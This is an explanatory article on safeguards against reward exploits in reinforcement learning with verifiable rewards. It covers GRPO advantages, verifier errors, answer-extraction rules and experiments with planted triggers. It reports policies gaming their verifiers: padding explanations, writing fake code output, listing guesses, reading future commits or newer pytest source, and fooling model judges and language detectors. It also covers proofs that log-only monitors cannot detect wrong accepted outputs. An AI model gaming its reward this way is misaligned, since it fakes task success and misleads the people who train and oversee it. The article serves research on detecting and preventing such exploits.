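# Safeguards against reward exploits in open recipes for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

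## How verifiable-reward training pays a model and where it can be cheated

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a method of training language models in which a program checks each output to determine whether it earns a reward. Developers use it late in training, mostly for mathematics and code, where outputs are easy to check. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a published training procedure that kept the objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback but replaced the learned reward model with a verification function. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on the effects of errors in the checking program, reports that most open reasoning models now rely on RLVR.

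The check that determines the reward usually covers less than the full task. A test suite runs a program on only a few inputs, and an answer key contains only the last line of a solution. An output can therefore pass the check but fail the task, and once the model produces such outputs, training makes them more common. In response, projects that publish their methods have added safeguards at nearly every step between the model's text and the final reward.

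### One training step

For example, a competition problem might be stored with its answer, 90. The model being trained makes several separate attempts at the problem, called rollouts. This model is called the policy because the theory treats it as a probability distribution over outputs. For an agent that edits files and runs commands, a rollout includes those actions as well as the text.

The verifier then gives each rollout a score, usually 1 or 0. For mathematics, it first runs an answer extractor to find the answer in the text, such as the contents of a box that the prompt requires. It then compares the answer with the reference by matching strings, allowing a numeric tolerance, or doing symbolic algebra. For code, it runs the submitted program against tests.

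Many recipes add further terms. A format reward encourages the model to structure its output correctly, for example by putting the reasoning between the right tags. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its reasoning model, describes adding an accuracy reward and a format reward with equal weight. A length term penalizes long outputs. Recipes often also include a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from a reference model. Standard implementations of the training algorithm put this penalty in the loss rather than in the reward. Finally, the algorithm updates the policy's weights so that rollouts with above-average reward become more probable and the rest less probable.

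Training produces too many rollouts for people to read. DeepSeek drew 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions per step, or 512 in total. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports 16 rollouts for each of 1,568 prompts per step, or about 25,000 rollouts and three billion tokens.

### The arithmetic of GRPO

"Better than average" has an exact meaning in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1 and most recipes since. An older method, PPO, trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without that network and uses the other rollouts for the same prompt as the yardstick. For n rollouts with rewards r₁ to rₙ, the advantage of rollout i is

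Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

Suppose the prompt asks for a function that returns the median of a list, and eight rollouts produce eight functions, of which two pass the tests. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The variance is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²)/8 = 0.1875, so the standard deviation is 0.433. Each passing rollout gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each failing one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. (This divides by the group size, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) writes it out. Code that divides by one less than the group size gives +1.62 and −0.54.)

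Now suppose the tests contain only lists of odd length. One passing function is correct, and the other sorts the list and returns the middle element, which is wrong for most lists of even length. Both have reward 1 and therefore advantage +1.73, so the update pushes up the probability of each by the same rule, which has no term for correctness. Gupta and Joshi make the general point that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts. Every token in a rollout also carries the same advantage, so if a rollout spends ten minutes on honest debugging and then copies a leaked answer, the update reinforces both the debugging and the copying.

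Dividing by the standard deviation increases the advantage of a rare success. If only one rollout in eight passes, its advantage is +2.65 and the others get −0.38. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on these methods, notes that advantages grow whenever nearly all rollouts fail or nearly all pass. The first case matters more for exploits. On a problem the policy cannot yet solve, a trick that fools the verifier will often be the only rewarded rollout in its group, and it is reinforced more strongly than a correct answer to an easier problem would be. If all eight rollouts fail, every advantage is zero, so a single trick can supply the group's entire reward signal. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division, which reduces the lone rollout's advantage to 0.875 but leaves it positive.

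### False positives, false negatives and exploits

A false positive is a wrong output that the verifier rewards, like the median function that works only on odd-length lists. A false negative is a correct output that the verifier does not reward, as when a string comparison rejects "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2". If another rollout in the group passes, the rejected output gets a negative advantage, and training makes a correct solution less likely.

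*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) defines the false-positive rate as the share of all wrong outputs that the verifier accepts. In the median example that rate is one in seven, yet half of the outputs the update reinforces are wrong. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) tracks q, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, alongside p, the probability that the verifier accepts an output. The probability of a correct output is then p(1 − q), but the training objective depends only on p. If p rises from 0.25 to 0.60 while q rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the reward curve goes up while the rate of correct outputs falls by about half, from 12.5% to 6%.

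Moya and colleagues also derive when this happens, for an idealised policy that follows the exact gradient against a fixed verifier with no false negatives. Correctness falls while reward rises whenever p times the growth rate of q exceeds (1 − q) times the growth rate of p. This means that the loss from more of the accepted outputs being wrong exceeds the gain from more outputs being accepted. They also find a feedback loop in which, other things equal, a larger wrong share contributes more to the gradient and so tends to increase further. Whether this growth escalates depends on the policy at that moment, since an update towards correct answers can also move the policy away from wrong ones.

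An exploit is a way of earning reward without doing the intended task that becomes more frequent during training. A false positive becomes an exploit only if the policy can repeat what triggered it. If a verifier errs at random, with false-positive rate ρ⁺ and false-negative rate ρ⁻, the learning signal is multiplied by 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. As long as that factor is above zero, the policy mostly learns the right thing, but more slowly. If the errors depend on a feature of the output, the policy can learn to produce that feature. Gupta and Joshi describe controlled arithmetic experiments in which Egashira and colleagues planted such errors on purpose. With a verifier that wrongly rewarded the keyword "python", the share of problems solved on one attempt ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% with a clean verifier. The policy never learned to use a planted trigger that worked only half the time. A verifier's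 overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to the damage, because a rare error that the policy can trigger every time can do more harm than a common random error.

The policy can find such a trigger without reading the verifier's code. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* points out that repeated reward feedback is enough, because the policy samples outputs, the verifier scores them, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

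What counts as a false positive depends on what the designer meant to reward. A right answer reached through two mistakes that cancel out is a false positive if the aim is sound reasoning, but not if the aim is only correct answers. Most recipes for mathematics reward only the final answer.

### Where exploits enter

The first weak point is the text parser. If it scans the whole response for the reference answer, a rollout that lists every plausible number will earn the reward. The comparison step can also be too loose. One audit in Gupta and Joshi's survey found a checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or larger.

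Added reward terms can be exploited even when the verifier makes no error. If half the rollouts in a group use the right tags and none solves the problem, an equal-weight format reward gives the tagged rollouts an advantage of +1 for the tags alone. Length terms can likewise reward responses just for being short or long. The algorithm itself may also favour a certain length. *OR Else* (2026) recounts that Dr. GRPO's developers identified a bias in GRPO that can favour longer responses. Added reward terms are common, and *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) observes that developers frequently build rewards from several components and introduce them in stages.

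For code, the tests are the obvious weak point. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies naturally occurring errors, rather than injected ones, in a test suite already in use. These errors persist from one rollout to the next, which an exploit requires. However, a gap in one problem's tests is of little use on another problem unless the same shortcut works on both, as hard-coding the expected outputs does for many problems.

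A policy can also exploit the environment in which its code runs. With access to a command line, it can sometimes edit the tests or find the answer in the environment. Training tasks for software agents often start from an old version of a real project and ask for a repair that its maintainers later made, and the later version may still be accessible. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that tended during training to look through future commits, which record the fix, and measures this behavior by counting commands such as "git log --all". *MiMo-V2.6* describes an agent that was assigned a bug in the testing tool pytest, installed a newer release of pytest and read the repaired source. In such cases the tests are sound and the patch may be correct, but the policy has not done the work that the reward was meant to encourage.

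The last part that can be cheated is the model judge, in recipes that use one. Language models that grade answers can accept absurd inputs, and Gupta and Joshi cite one study in which judges approved a response that was only a single colon. This matters more when the judge can grant rewards, because fooling it then creates a new false positive. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the American company Reflection, describes a judge that examines only rollouts that have already passed their tests and can only take reward away, so fooling it leaves an existing false positive in place.

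An incorrect answer key also produces false positives, but it rarely leads to exploits because the policy has no general way to detect which keys are incorrect.

### Why open recipes turned to rules

DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, set the pattern. Its developers chose not to score reasoning tasks with a neural reward model, a network trained to predict how good an output is. They had observed that such models are susceptible to reward hacking, or exploiting the reward, during large-scale reinforcement learning, and retraining them takes compute and complicates the pipeline. A network's score is an approximation with many errors, and a policy optimised against it for a long time tends to find them. DeepSeek did use learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, which rules could not score adequately, but it confined the preference-based rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 steps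 in the final stage because longer exposure risked reward hacking.

The results made the argument more persuasive. With rule-based rewards and no human-written solutions to imitate, DeepSeek-R1-Zero went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Outsiders could copy the reward at little cost because it needed only an answer key and a short program, with no human raters. But it was less safe than many assumed. Gupta and Joshi quote an earlier survey that presented RLVR as effectively eliminating reward hacking because nobody can trick a compiler. A compiler may be hard to trick, but a model may still be able to exploit a project's tests, parser or file system. DeepSeek's choice removed one large source of exploits but left the gaps in the verifier itself, which are easier to inspect and patch than a network's weights.

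### What "open" covers, and what it leaves out

An open recipe is a training procedure published with enough detail, code, data or weights for outsiders to inspect or repeat the reward design. An open-weight release provides the finished model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reserves "fully open" for releases that also provide the training data, code, intermediate checkpoints and logs. This extra disclosure affects what anyone can conclude about rewards because, according to the paper, a spurious reward can raise scores as well as a true one if the base model's undisclosed training data included the evaluation questions.

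Nine recipes recur in what follows:

- Tülu 3 (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, gave RLVR its name and applied it to mathematics and precise instruction-following.
- DeepSeek-R1 (2025) popularised rule-based rewards with GRPO, and DeepSeek released its weights.
- SimpleRL-Zoo (2025), from researchers in Hong Kong, ran one simple recipe on ten open base models of different families and sizes.
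- Open-Reasoner-Zero (2025), from StepFun and Tsinghua University, trained base models directly with PPO.
- DAPO (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua, modified GRPO for long reasoning and came with code and data.
- AceReason-Nemotron (2025), from NVIDIA, trained smaller reasoning models first on mathematics and then on code.
- Olmo 3 (2025), also from the Allen Institute, is the most completely documented of the nine.
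- MiMo-V2.6 (2026) trained software agents at large scale, and Xiaomi opened its training dynamics, environments and framework.
- Beam (2026) is a 501-billion-parameter model whose weights Reflection released on October 16, as Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, reported, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence according to FutureSearch.

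It is much easier to learn which safeguards these projects chose than whether they worked. The choices appear in configuration files or reports, but testing one requires an ablation, a second run with that component removed, and runs are expensive. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for the larger MiMo-V2.6 model, and Beam's run used 10,500 GPUs for four weeks. Safeguards can also change during a run. Reflection rewrote its judge's rubrics as the model discovered new hacks, so no single fixed design produced the finished model.

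Existing ablations tend to be small and to change several things at once. Xiaomi compared training with and without its online grader at a batch size of 128, but the grader both cancels the reward of confirmed cheats and ranks honest solutions by quality, and the comparison cannot separate the two effects. An ablation that isolated one effect would still need a way to count exploits. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) explains that this is difficult because the true reward is normally unavailable for an individual rollout, so researchers infer hacking from benchmarks, probes or anecdotes. That project avoided the problem by building tasks from executable policy rules, for which a program can compute the exact reward, and then damaging the verifier one stage at a time.

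## How to tell whether a safeguard removed an exploit or moved it

The training reward curve is hard to interpret after a project adds a safeguard, though projects usually check it because the trainer logs it at every step. A stricter verifier should lower the reward at first, because it no longer rewards some wrong outputs. If the reward later recovers, the policy may have learned more of the task or found another exploit.

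Suppose the acceptance rate p rises from 0.50 to 0.80 over a run, while q, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, rises from 0.10 to 0.50. The trainer logs p but has no way to log q, so the reward curve shows a large improvement even though the share of outputs that are both accepted and correct, p(1 − q), falls from 0.45 to 0.40.

### What the training record cannot reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that a monitor cannot tell from training logs alone, however detailed, whether a verifier accepted wrong outputs. Their monitor sees every prompt, output, reward, gradient and weight. They compare two cases with the same verifier, one in which every accepted output is correct and one in which some are wrong. Training responds only to the verifier's rewards, so with the same random choices both runs sample the same outputs, make the same updates and leave identical logs. A monitor that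 reads only the logs must give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them.

By similar reasoning, no such monitor can reliably identify the wrong outputs, even given that some exist. No correction computed from the record can guarantee fewer wrong outputs without also losing correct ones, because the record would look the same if the wrong and correct outputs were swapped. Regularization has the same limit because it uses only the policy and the verifier.

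These results are about guarantees, so a monitor may still work on some tasks. Someone who knows the task can rule out many of the alternatives, but only by using knowledge that comes from outside the reward. For example, a program that overwrites its own tests is cheating on any sensible reading.

Moya and colleagues also ran the experiment on a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B. The model had to replace each of six digits with a two-digit code, and the verifier checked only the last two of the resulting twelve digits. Every prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned the reward. Before GRPO, fine-tuning had taught the model to copy the hint some of the time. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the share of test answers that the verifier accepted had risen from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct had fallen from 30.5% to 2.2%.

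Their remedy is to audit some of the accepted outputs, meaning to look up whether they are really correct. From the audits they estimate h, the direction in weight space that makes wrong accepted outputs more likely, and they push the policy the other way. Doing only this can suppress correct outputs as well, because both kinds depend on the same weights. So they first remove the part of h that lies along g, the gradient of the acceptance rate:

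v = h − (g·h / ‖g‖²) g

Subtracting v leaves the growth of p unchanged, to a first approximation. If the verifier accepts every correct output, p is the combined probability of correct outputs and wrong accepted outputs, so any probability the correction takes from the wrong ones goes to the correct ones. Test correctness reached 97.2% with every accepted output audited and 95.2% with a quarter audited, which took about 72 audits per run instead of 293.

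The projection seems to matter less than the audits. With full auditing, subtracting h directly started more slowly but ended at 98.4%. The audits in this experiment were error-free and there was one obvious exploit to find, so the figures are little help in estimating how many audits a large coding run would need.

### The comparisons a safeguard needs

An oracle reward can help show whether a safeguard removed an exploit or moved it. The oracle must score the same rollouts as the verifier, or a random sample of them. It must also stay out of training, because a policy trained against it can learn to exploit it too. For code, the oracle might be a much larger test suite. For mathematics, re-scoring with a second answer extractor is an approximation that takes little extra work.

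The oracle shows what happened during one run. To attribute the result to the safeguard, a project also needs runs without it, with the same compute and more than one random seed. Equal compute matters because many verifier errors slow learning, so a run that stops early can look worse than it would have if it had continued.

A project that runs one seed with a safeguard and one without could easily mistake luck for the safeguard's effect, because results vary so much between seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model and found that changing the seed moved accuracy more than any change of data or recipe it tested. It estimates that detecting its largest effect, 6.3 percentage points, would take about 11 seeds per arm, and that detecting an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier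 is Good Enough*, put a single run on short Python problems at about 64 GPU-hours, so two arms of 11 seeds would take roughly 1,400 GPU-hours. Exploits can vary just as much between seeds, and Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with a model judge in which 5 of 10 seeds collapsed.

The third check is to measure the model's score properly before training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models and found that most had under-reported the starting model's score. In several cases, the trained model was worse than the starting model when measured properly. Decoding settings alone can make a starting model's score look this much lower. In one set of arithmetic tests, untrained Qwen3-1.7B-Base solved 20.6% of problems at a sampling temperature of 1 and 53.3% at 0.6. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) re-evaluated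 recent reasoning models under one standard and found that many reported gains did not hold up against well-tuned baselines.

Even a real gain over the untrained model may not come from the reward. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with rewards decided by coin tosses, on prompts that contained a mathematics instruction followed by random tokens. Accuracy rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The algorithm may partly explain this. In a toy problem with two equally good actions, Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that GRPO drifted towards whichever action the starting model preferred. A random-reward run is therefore a useful extra control, because it shows how much of the gain would have appeared whatever the verifier rewarded.

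### Planted errors with a known answer

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) ran the arithmetic experiments with the planted "python" trigger, reported in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so answers could be checked exactly. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B with the DAPO algorithm for up to 500 steps, planted one kind of error at a time in a correct verifier, and tracked the true score throughout.

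The experiments compare random reward errors, such as rewarding a wrong output on a coin toss, with systematic ones, which depend on some property of the question or output. The table gives the share of 500 fresh problems that the trained models solved in one attempt.

| What the verifier did wrong | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Untrained model) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Nothing | 85.6% | 93.5% |
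| Rewarded a random half of wrong outputs | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejected a random half of correct outputs | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejected correct outputs with a common LaTeX marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rewarded answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Rewarded any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Rewarded any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues say that random errors and systematic false negatives delay training, so the score lags behind the clean run but ends near it. OLMo's 80.0% is only loosely near the clean score, but the last three rows are clearly different. There, systematic false positives made the policy plateau or collapse. The pattern held over three seeds, and also for a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

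The two keywords had different effects because each came with different behavior. With "Certainly", the policy opened with the word and then mostly did the arithmetic correctly. Once nearly every output earned the reward, the advantages vanished and the policy stopped improving. With "python", the policy wrote code it couldn't run and made up the output, so every update towards the trigger also made it less likely to work out the sum.

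To measure this, they defined a trigger's conditional advantage as the average advantage, under the exact verifier, of the outputs that contain it. They repeated the experiment with about 60 three-word phrases. "To the result" appeared in 12.1% of the untrained model's outputs and had a conditional advantage of +0.27, and when it was rewarded, the score levelled off at 0.68. "Reason step by" was about as common, at 12.8%, but had a conditional advantage of −0.13. The policy learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering, and its score fell to 0.02. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage, −0.14, but appeared in only 5.9% of outputs, and it did not spread. "Add the first" was rarer, at 5.1%, but had a conditional advantage of +0.21, and training amplified it along with correct arithmetic until the score levelled off at 0.72. A rare trigger therefore tends to fade if the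 outputs that contain it are worse than average, but can spread if they are better. A common trigger can spread in either case, and whether the score plateaus or collapses depends largely on what else the model does when it produces the trigger.

The verifier's initial error rate does not predict any of this. In one test, the range of near-miss answers that the verifier accepted was halved to include only those above the right answer or only those below it. The new verifier made strictly fewer errors, but the models trained with it were worse, probably because the one-sided reward taught them to overestimate or underestimate. An audit of the untrained model's outputs would have made this change look like an improvement.

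Another test shows an exploit moving. A verifier that rejected every correct answer written in English led Qwen to answer in Chinese. OLMo learned to fool the language detector by repeating certain English words.

Using the exact verifier on one training step in ten was enough to turn a plateau into a delay, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on one step in two. In most cases the policy kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. An evaluation therefore needs the true score to detect the recovery and a count of triggers to detect that the faulty verifier could still be fooled.

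### An exact score for every rollout

The arithmetic study used artificial errors, but *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* tests shortcuts closer to those designers take. Its tasks use access rules that allow or block an action based on ten features, such as the user's role and the target domain. The model must explain a decision by citing the features that caused it. Because there are only 124,416 combinations of features, a program can find every minimal set that determines the decision and score an explanation exactly for both missing and irrelevant features.

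Training a 4-billion-parameter policy for 150 steps with the exact reward raised its true score on held-out rules from 0.731 to an average of 0.871 over two seeds. The researchers then trained against weaker verifiers while scoring every rollout with the exact one. One weaker verifier checked only whether the features cited in an explanation were enough to determine the decision, so it did not penalize irrelevant ones. The policy learned to add irrelevant features, and a typical explanation late in training cited eight features when only three mattered. The weaker verifier's score finished at 0.940, while the true score fell to 0.667. The explanations did not get longer, so a length check would not have detected the padding.

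A verifier that checked only the final decision failed differently. Almost every rollout got the decision right, so the rewards within each group were equal on 137 of the 150 steps, which gave the policy no learning signal. The policy's true score ended at 0.714. Outdated rules and coarser categories did little harm because they changed the scores but had little effect on which explanation scored higher. Using a language model to extract the cited features did no measurable harm either, though only one run tested it.

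The paper proposes testing a verifier before training by giving it pairs of explanations and measuring how often it scores the worse one higher. This selection error was 0.504 for the decision-only verifier, no better than chance, and 0.208 for the verifier against which the policy padded its explanations. When the same selection error reached the policy, verifiers that scored explanations too high did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored them too low.

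The padding reappeared in a second implementation. The damage was positive in all ten runs, but it was between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original. Five attempts to explain the difference failed. The test looks useful for deciding which verifier to worry about, but much less useful for predicting how much damage a bad one will do.

### Why random errors do less harm

Several studies conclude that RLVR works well even with a faulty verifier. Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems and inverted every test result in a random fraction of groups. With up to 20% of groups inverted, the average score late in training stayed within one percentage point of the clean run, although the confidence interval at 20% included a loss of 2.9 points.

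Inverting all the rewards in a group reverses the sign of every advantage. If this happens with probability f, the expected advantage is (1 − f)A + f(−A) = (1 − 2f)A. At f = 0.2, the policy still gets 60% of the signal on average, in the right direction. The errors are redrawn each time a problem comes up, so the policy can't learn a consistent pattern from them. Plesner and colleagues note that their controlled noise does not model persistent blind spots.

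*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) gives the general version. Its J is the earlier factor 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, which is the share of correct outputs accepted minus the share of wrong outputs accepted. In the paper's model, the expected advantage of a correct output exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the reward. If J is above zero, errors slow learning without changing where it ends. If J is zero, learning stops, and if J is below zero, it reverses.

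The "Certainly" plateau fits this account. As the trigger spreads, the verifier accepts nearly all wrong outputs as well as all correct ones, so J falls to about zero and learning stops. The "python" collapse does not fit, because that verifier never rejected a correct output. J therefore could not go below zero, and the theory predicts at worst a standstill. The mismatch arises because the theory assumes every wrong output has the same chance of a reward, whereas a trigger concentrates the rewards on one kind of wrong output, which the policy can learn to produce.

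The results are compatible because they concern different errors. Comparing their percentages directly can also be misleading. Plesner and colleagues' 20% is a share of groups, whereas *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* applied a 15% error rate separately to each of ten features. This corrupted about 80% of rollouts, and the true score ended at 0.678.

Wrong answer keys fall in between because they persist, but a wrong answer that earns the reward on one question doesn't help on the next. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct keys with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. In most settings, results stayed close to those of clean training with up to 30% of keys replaced. Qwen tolerated 70% on mathematics, while Llama's results declined at 50%.

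In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) rechecked the supposedly wrong answers behind an earlier claim of robustness to noisy data and found that about 16% were correct. After they removed those, a model trained only on wrong answers scored 9 points lower on the MATH-500 benchmark than one trained on clean data, and about the same as one rewarded just for putting its answer in a box. That loss is far less severe than the "python" collapse. In the leaky-test-suite experiment, gaps in a real test suite raised the training reward but left held-out accuracy unchanged.

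### Four verdicts

The sections that follow give each safeguard one of four verdicts, depending on what its evidence can support.

A safeguard has reduced an exploit if, by the oracle's count, the run with it produces fewer wrong accepted outputs than the run without it and at least as many correct ones. The drop in wrong outputs must be larger than the variation between seeds. Showing that the original exploit has disappeared is not enough, because the model may have switched to another.

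A safeguard has relocated an exploit if the policy uses the old exploit less but gets unearned reward some other way, as OLMo did with the language detector. The new exploit can also fool the oracle. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which replacing simple judges with reasoning judges led the policy to write outputs that also fooled the stronger judge used to evaluate it.

Some safeguards reduce false positives but add false negatives. Suppose an old check accepts 500 of 1,000 rollouts, 100 of them wrong, and a stricter check accepts 400 of the same 1,000, 20 of them wrong. The share of accepted outputs that are wrong, q, falls from 0.20 to 0.05, but only 380 correct outputs now earn the reward instead of 400. The stricter check may well be worth using, since systematic false negatives mostly delayed training in the arithmetic experiments. The oracle has to score rejected outputs too to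 detect the added false negatives, because p(1 − q) includes only the correct outputs that the verifier accepted.

A safeguard may work, but it is untested if nobody has published a run without it or if the training reward was the only measure of the result. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defense against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.

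## Choosing which part of the output counts as the answer

A mathematics rollout may contain dozens of numbers, and the answer extractor has to identify which one counts as the answer. Its designer must choose where in the output to look, what marker to require, how to handle several marked answers, and how to compare the result with the reference. Each choice affects which kinds of guessing are rewarded.

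### Where to look and which marker to require

The loosest extractor searches the whole output. This is risky because a reasoning model writes many intermediate results and discarded candidates, and one of them may match the reference answer by chance. Many recipes therefore look only near the end. *AceReason-Nemotron* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) takes the answer from a LaTeX `\boxed{}` command that comes after the tag closing the model's reasoning. A rollout that runs out of tokens before closing its reasoning gets no reward, even if the right answer appears in it.

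The checker for DAPO's data limits the search by length instead. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.environments.dapo_math_verifier* (2025) is adapted from the version in verl, an open training library. It keeps only the last 300 characters of the output, finds the last "Answer:" in them and takes the rest of that line. According to a comment in the code, the limit is there for efficiency, and the longest answer in the MATH-500 benchmark has 159 characters. XTuner, another training library, uses the same limit in its checker for grade-school problems, also for speed. The limit also stops guesses scattered through the reasoning from earning a reward, but neither project gives that as its purpose.

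The DAPO checker applies a last-box rule only in a strict mode that users have to switch on. This mode takes the last box in the final 100 characters and requires an exact match, so it could never accept the 159-character answer. *ReSPO* (2026) used this mode to train models on DAPO's data.

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) requires two markers. It prompts the model to put the answer inside a pair of answer tags and warns that a program will extract it from a box. *Tulu 3* requires no marker for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and takes the last number in the output as the answer.

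A grader that requires a marker rejects some correct answers because they lack it. The requirement also teaches the policy where to write its answer, even if the recipe has no separate format reward. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) tested base models and their RLVR-trained versions, mostly on multiple-choice questions from outside mathematics. Among outputs with a readable answer, 26.6% of those from the base models contained a box, compared with 58.3% of those from the trained models.

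This shift in format can look like an improvement in ability. On one set of 500 science questions, accuracy rose by 30.6 points after training when measured with an extractor that accepted only boxed answers. With Lyu's extractor, which also accepts answers stated in the text, the gain on the same outputs was 9.8 points. Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, 82% of the gain measured with public extractors came from the change of format. The share was 2% for a 32-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO, whose base model already used the box when the prompt asked for it.

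### When the output contains several answers

Suppose the reference answer is 90 and the policy's output ends with "The total is 72. That leaves out the even cases, so it is 84. Adding the case n = 1 gives 90." The numbers 72, 84 and 90 are each in a box. The table shows how four rules score this output and one with the same boxes in reverse order.

| Rule | 72, 84, 90 | 90, 84, 72 | What a guessing policy can gain |
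|---|---|---|---|
| Take the first box | 0 | 1 | One guess, fixed once written |
| Take the last box | 1 | 0 | One guess, open to change until the end |
| Accept a match in any box | 1 | 1 | As many guesses as it writes |
| Reject unless there is exactly one box | 0 | 0 | One guess, lost if it writes another |

Only the any-box rule, which accepts a response if any boxed answer is correct, gives the policy a reason to list guesses. If the policy has narrowed a problem to three equally likely answers, boxing all three earns the reward every time, while boxing one earns it a third of the time. The policy can do this on almost any problem, so training would probably turn it into an exploit.

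With a first-box rule, nothing after the first box affects the reward, so the policy gains nothing by adding alternative answers later. However, the output that corrects itself twice and reaches 90 scores 0. If another rollout in the group passes, the update makes the corrections less likely along with the mistakes. The policy might then learn to finish its checks before it writes a box, which would be harmless, or to check less.

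A last-box rule rewards an output that corrects an earlier wrong answer. It also lets the policy put any number of discarded guesses before the final one without penalty, so a user may receive several conflicting answers. A single-box rule prevents this but rejects every correction that leaves an earlier box in place.

The choice matters less if the extractor ignores the reasoning. With such an extractor, all four rules would reward the policy if it had boxed 72 and 84 while reasoning and only 90 afterwards.

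Some correct outputs need more than one box. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) describes a problem with two valid lists of numbers, where the model put each list in its own box. One of verl's two checkers accepted this, but the other checker and the Math-Verify library rejected it. A box can also mark something other than the answer. HKUST NLP's *(Math) Evalution*, the documentation for an extraction tool, includes a solution that draws a box around a number to mean how many divisors it has. The last box contains 12, and the correct answer, 6, appears only in a sentence. All four box rules would reject that solution.

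### Which rule projects use

Last-match rules are the most common among these projects, perhaps because developers borrowed them from benchmark code. Lyu found a last-box rule in the evaluation code for MATH, the dataset of competition problems from which MATH-500 comes. Lyu also found one in Open-Reasoner-Zero's training code, which applies it inside the answer tags. *ARS-VLM* (2026), a paper on models that handle both images and text, takes the last complete box and gives a reward of 0 if there isn't one.

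Rules that grade the first boxed answer are hard to find in open recipes. The closest documented case is a GSM8K reward function distributed with the code for SimpleRL. Lyu reports that it takes the first number after a "####" marker. OpenAI's simple-evals takes the first "Answer:", but it is used to evaluate models, not train them. *MC-GRPO* (2026) also uses a first-match setting, but only to find the answer in the reference solution.

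Single-box rules are nearly as rare. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) gives code that returns no answer unless the text contains exactly one box. Verma's reason is that "a reward that guesses is a reward that can be gamed." The argument is about missing or malformed boxes, but the code treats a second box the same way. If a project ran this code on the full output of a reasoning model, a rollout with a draft answer boxed in the reasoning and a final answer boxed at the end would get no reward.

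*TinyLLaVA-Video-R1* (2025) has a related rule that the reasoning and answer tags may each appear only once. A rollout that breaks this rule gets no format reward, but it can still earn the accuracy reward if the extractor finds a correct answer.

| Checker | Where it looks | Which answer it takes | How it compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | After the reasoning | The box (no rule given for several) | Symbolic algebra |
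| Hu and colleagues | Inside the answer tags | The last box | Exact match |
| NVIDIA's DAPO checker, default | Last 300 characters | The last "Answer:" line | Text, after tidying |
| NVIDIA's DAPO checker, strict | Last 100 characters | The last box | Exact text |
| *Tulu 3*, on GSM8K | Whole output | The last number | Match with the reference |
| *ARS-VLM* | Whole output | The last complete box | Text or number |
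| Verma | Whole text it receives | The only box | Math-Verify |

Nobody appears to have published training runs that compare first-box, last-box and single-box rules on the same model. Hu and colleagues come closest to testing whether simpler reward functions are better in general. They report that complicated reward functions were unnecessary in preliminary experiments and could leave room for reward hacking, but they give no counts of exploits.

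### Comparing the answer with the reference

DAPO's default checker compares the extracted answer with the reference as text. It removes spaces and many unit words, keeps only what follows the last equals sign, and then requires the two strings to be identical. A list such as "72, 84, 90" on the answer line fails because the whole line has to match. But an answer with the wrong unit can pass because the checker deletes both "hours" and "dollars". Text comparison also rejects many correct answers. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) gives examples from Qwen3 models, such as 2√2 when the reference is √8.

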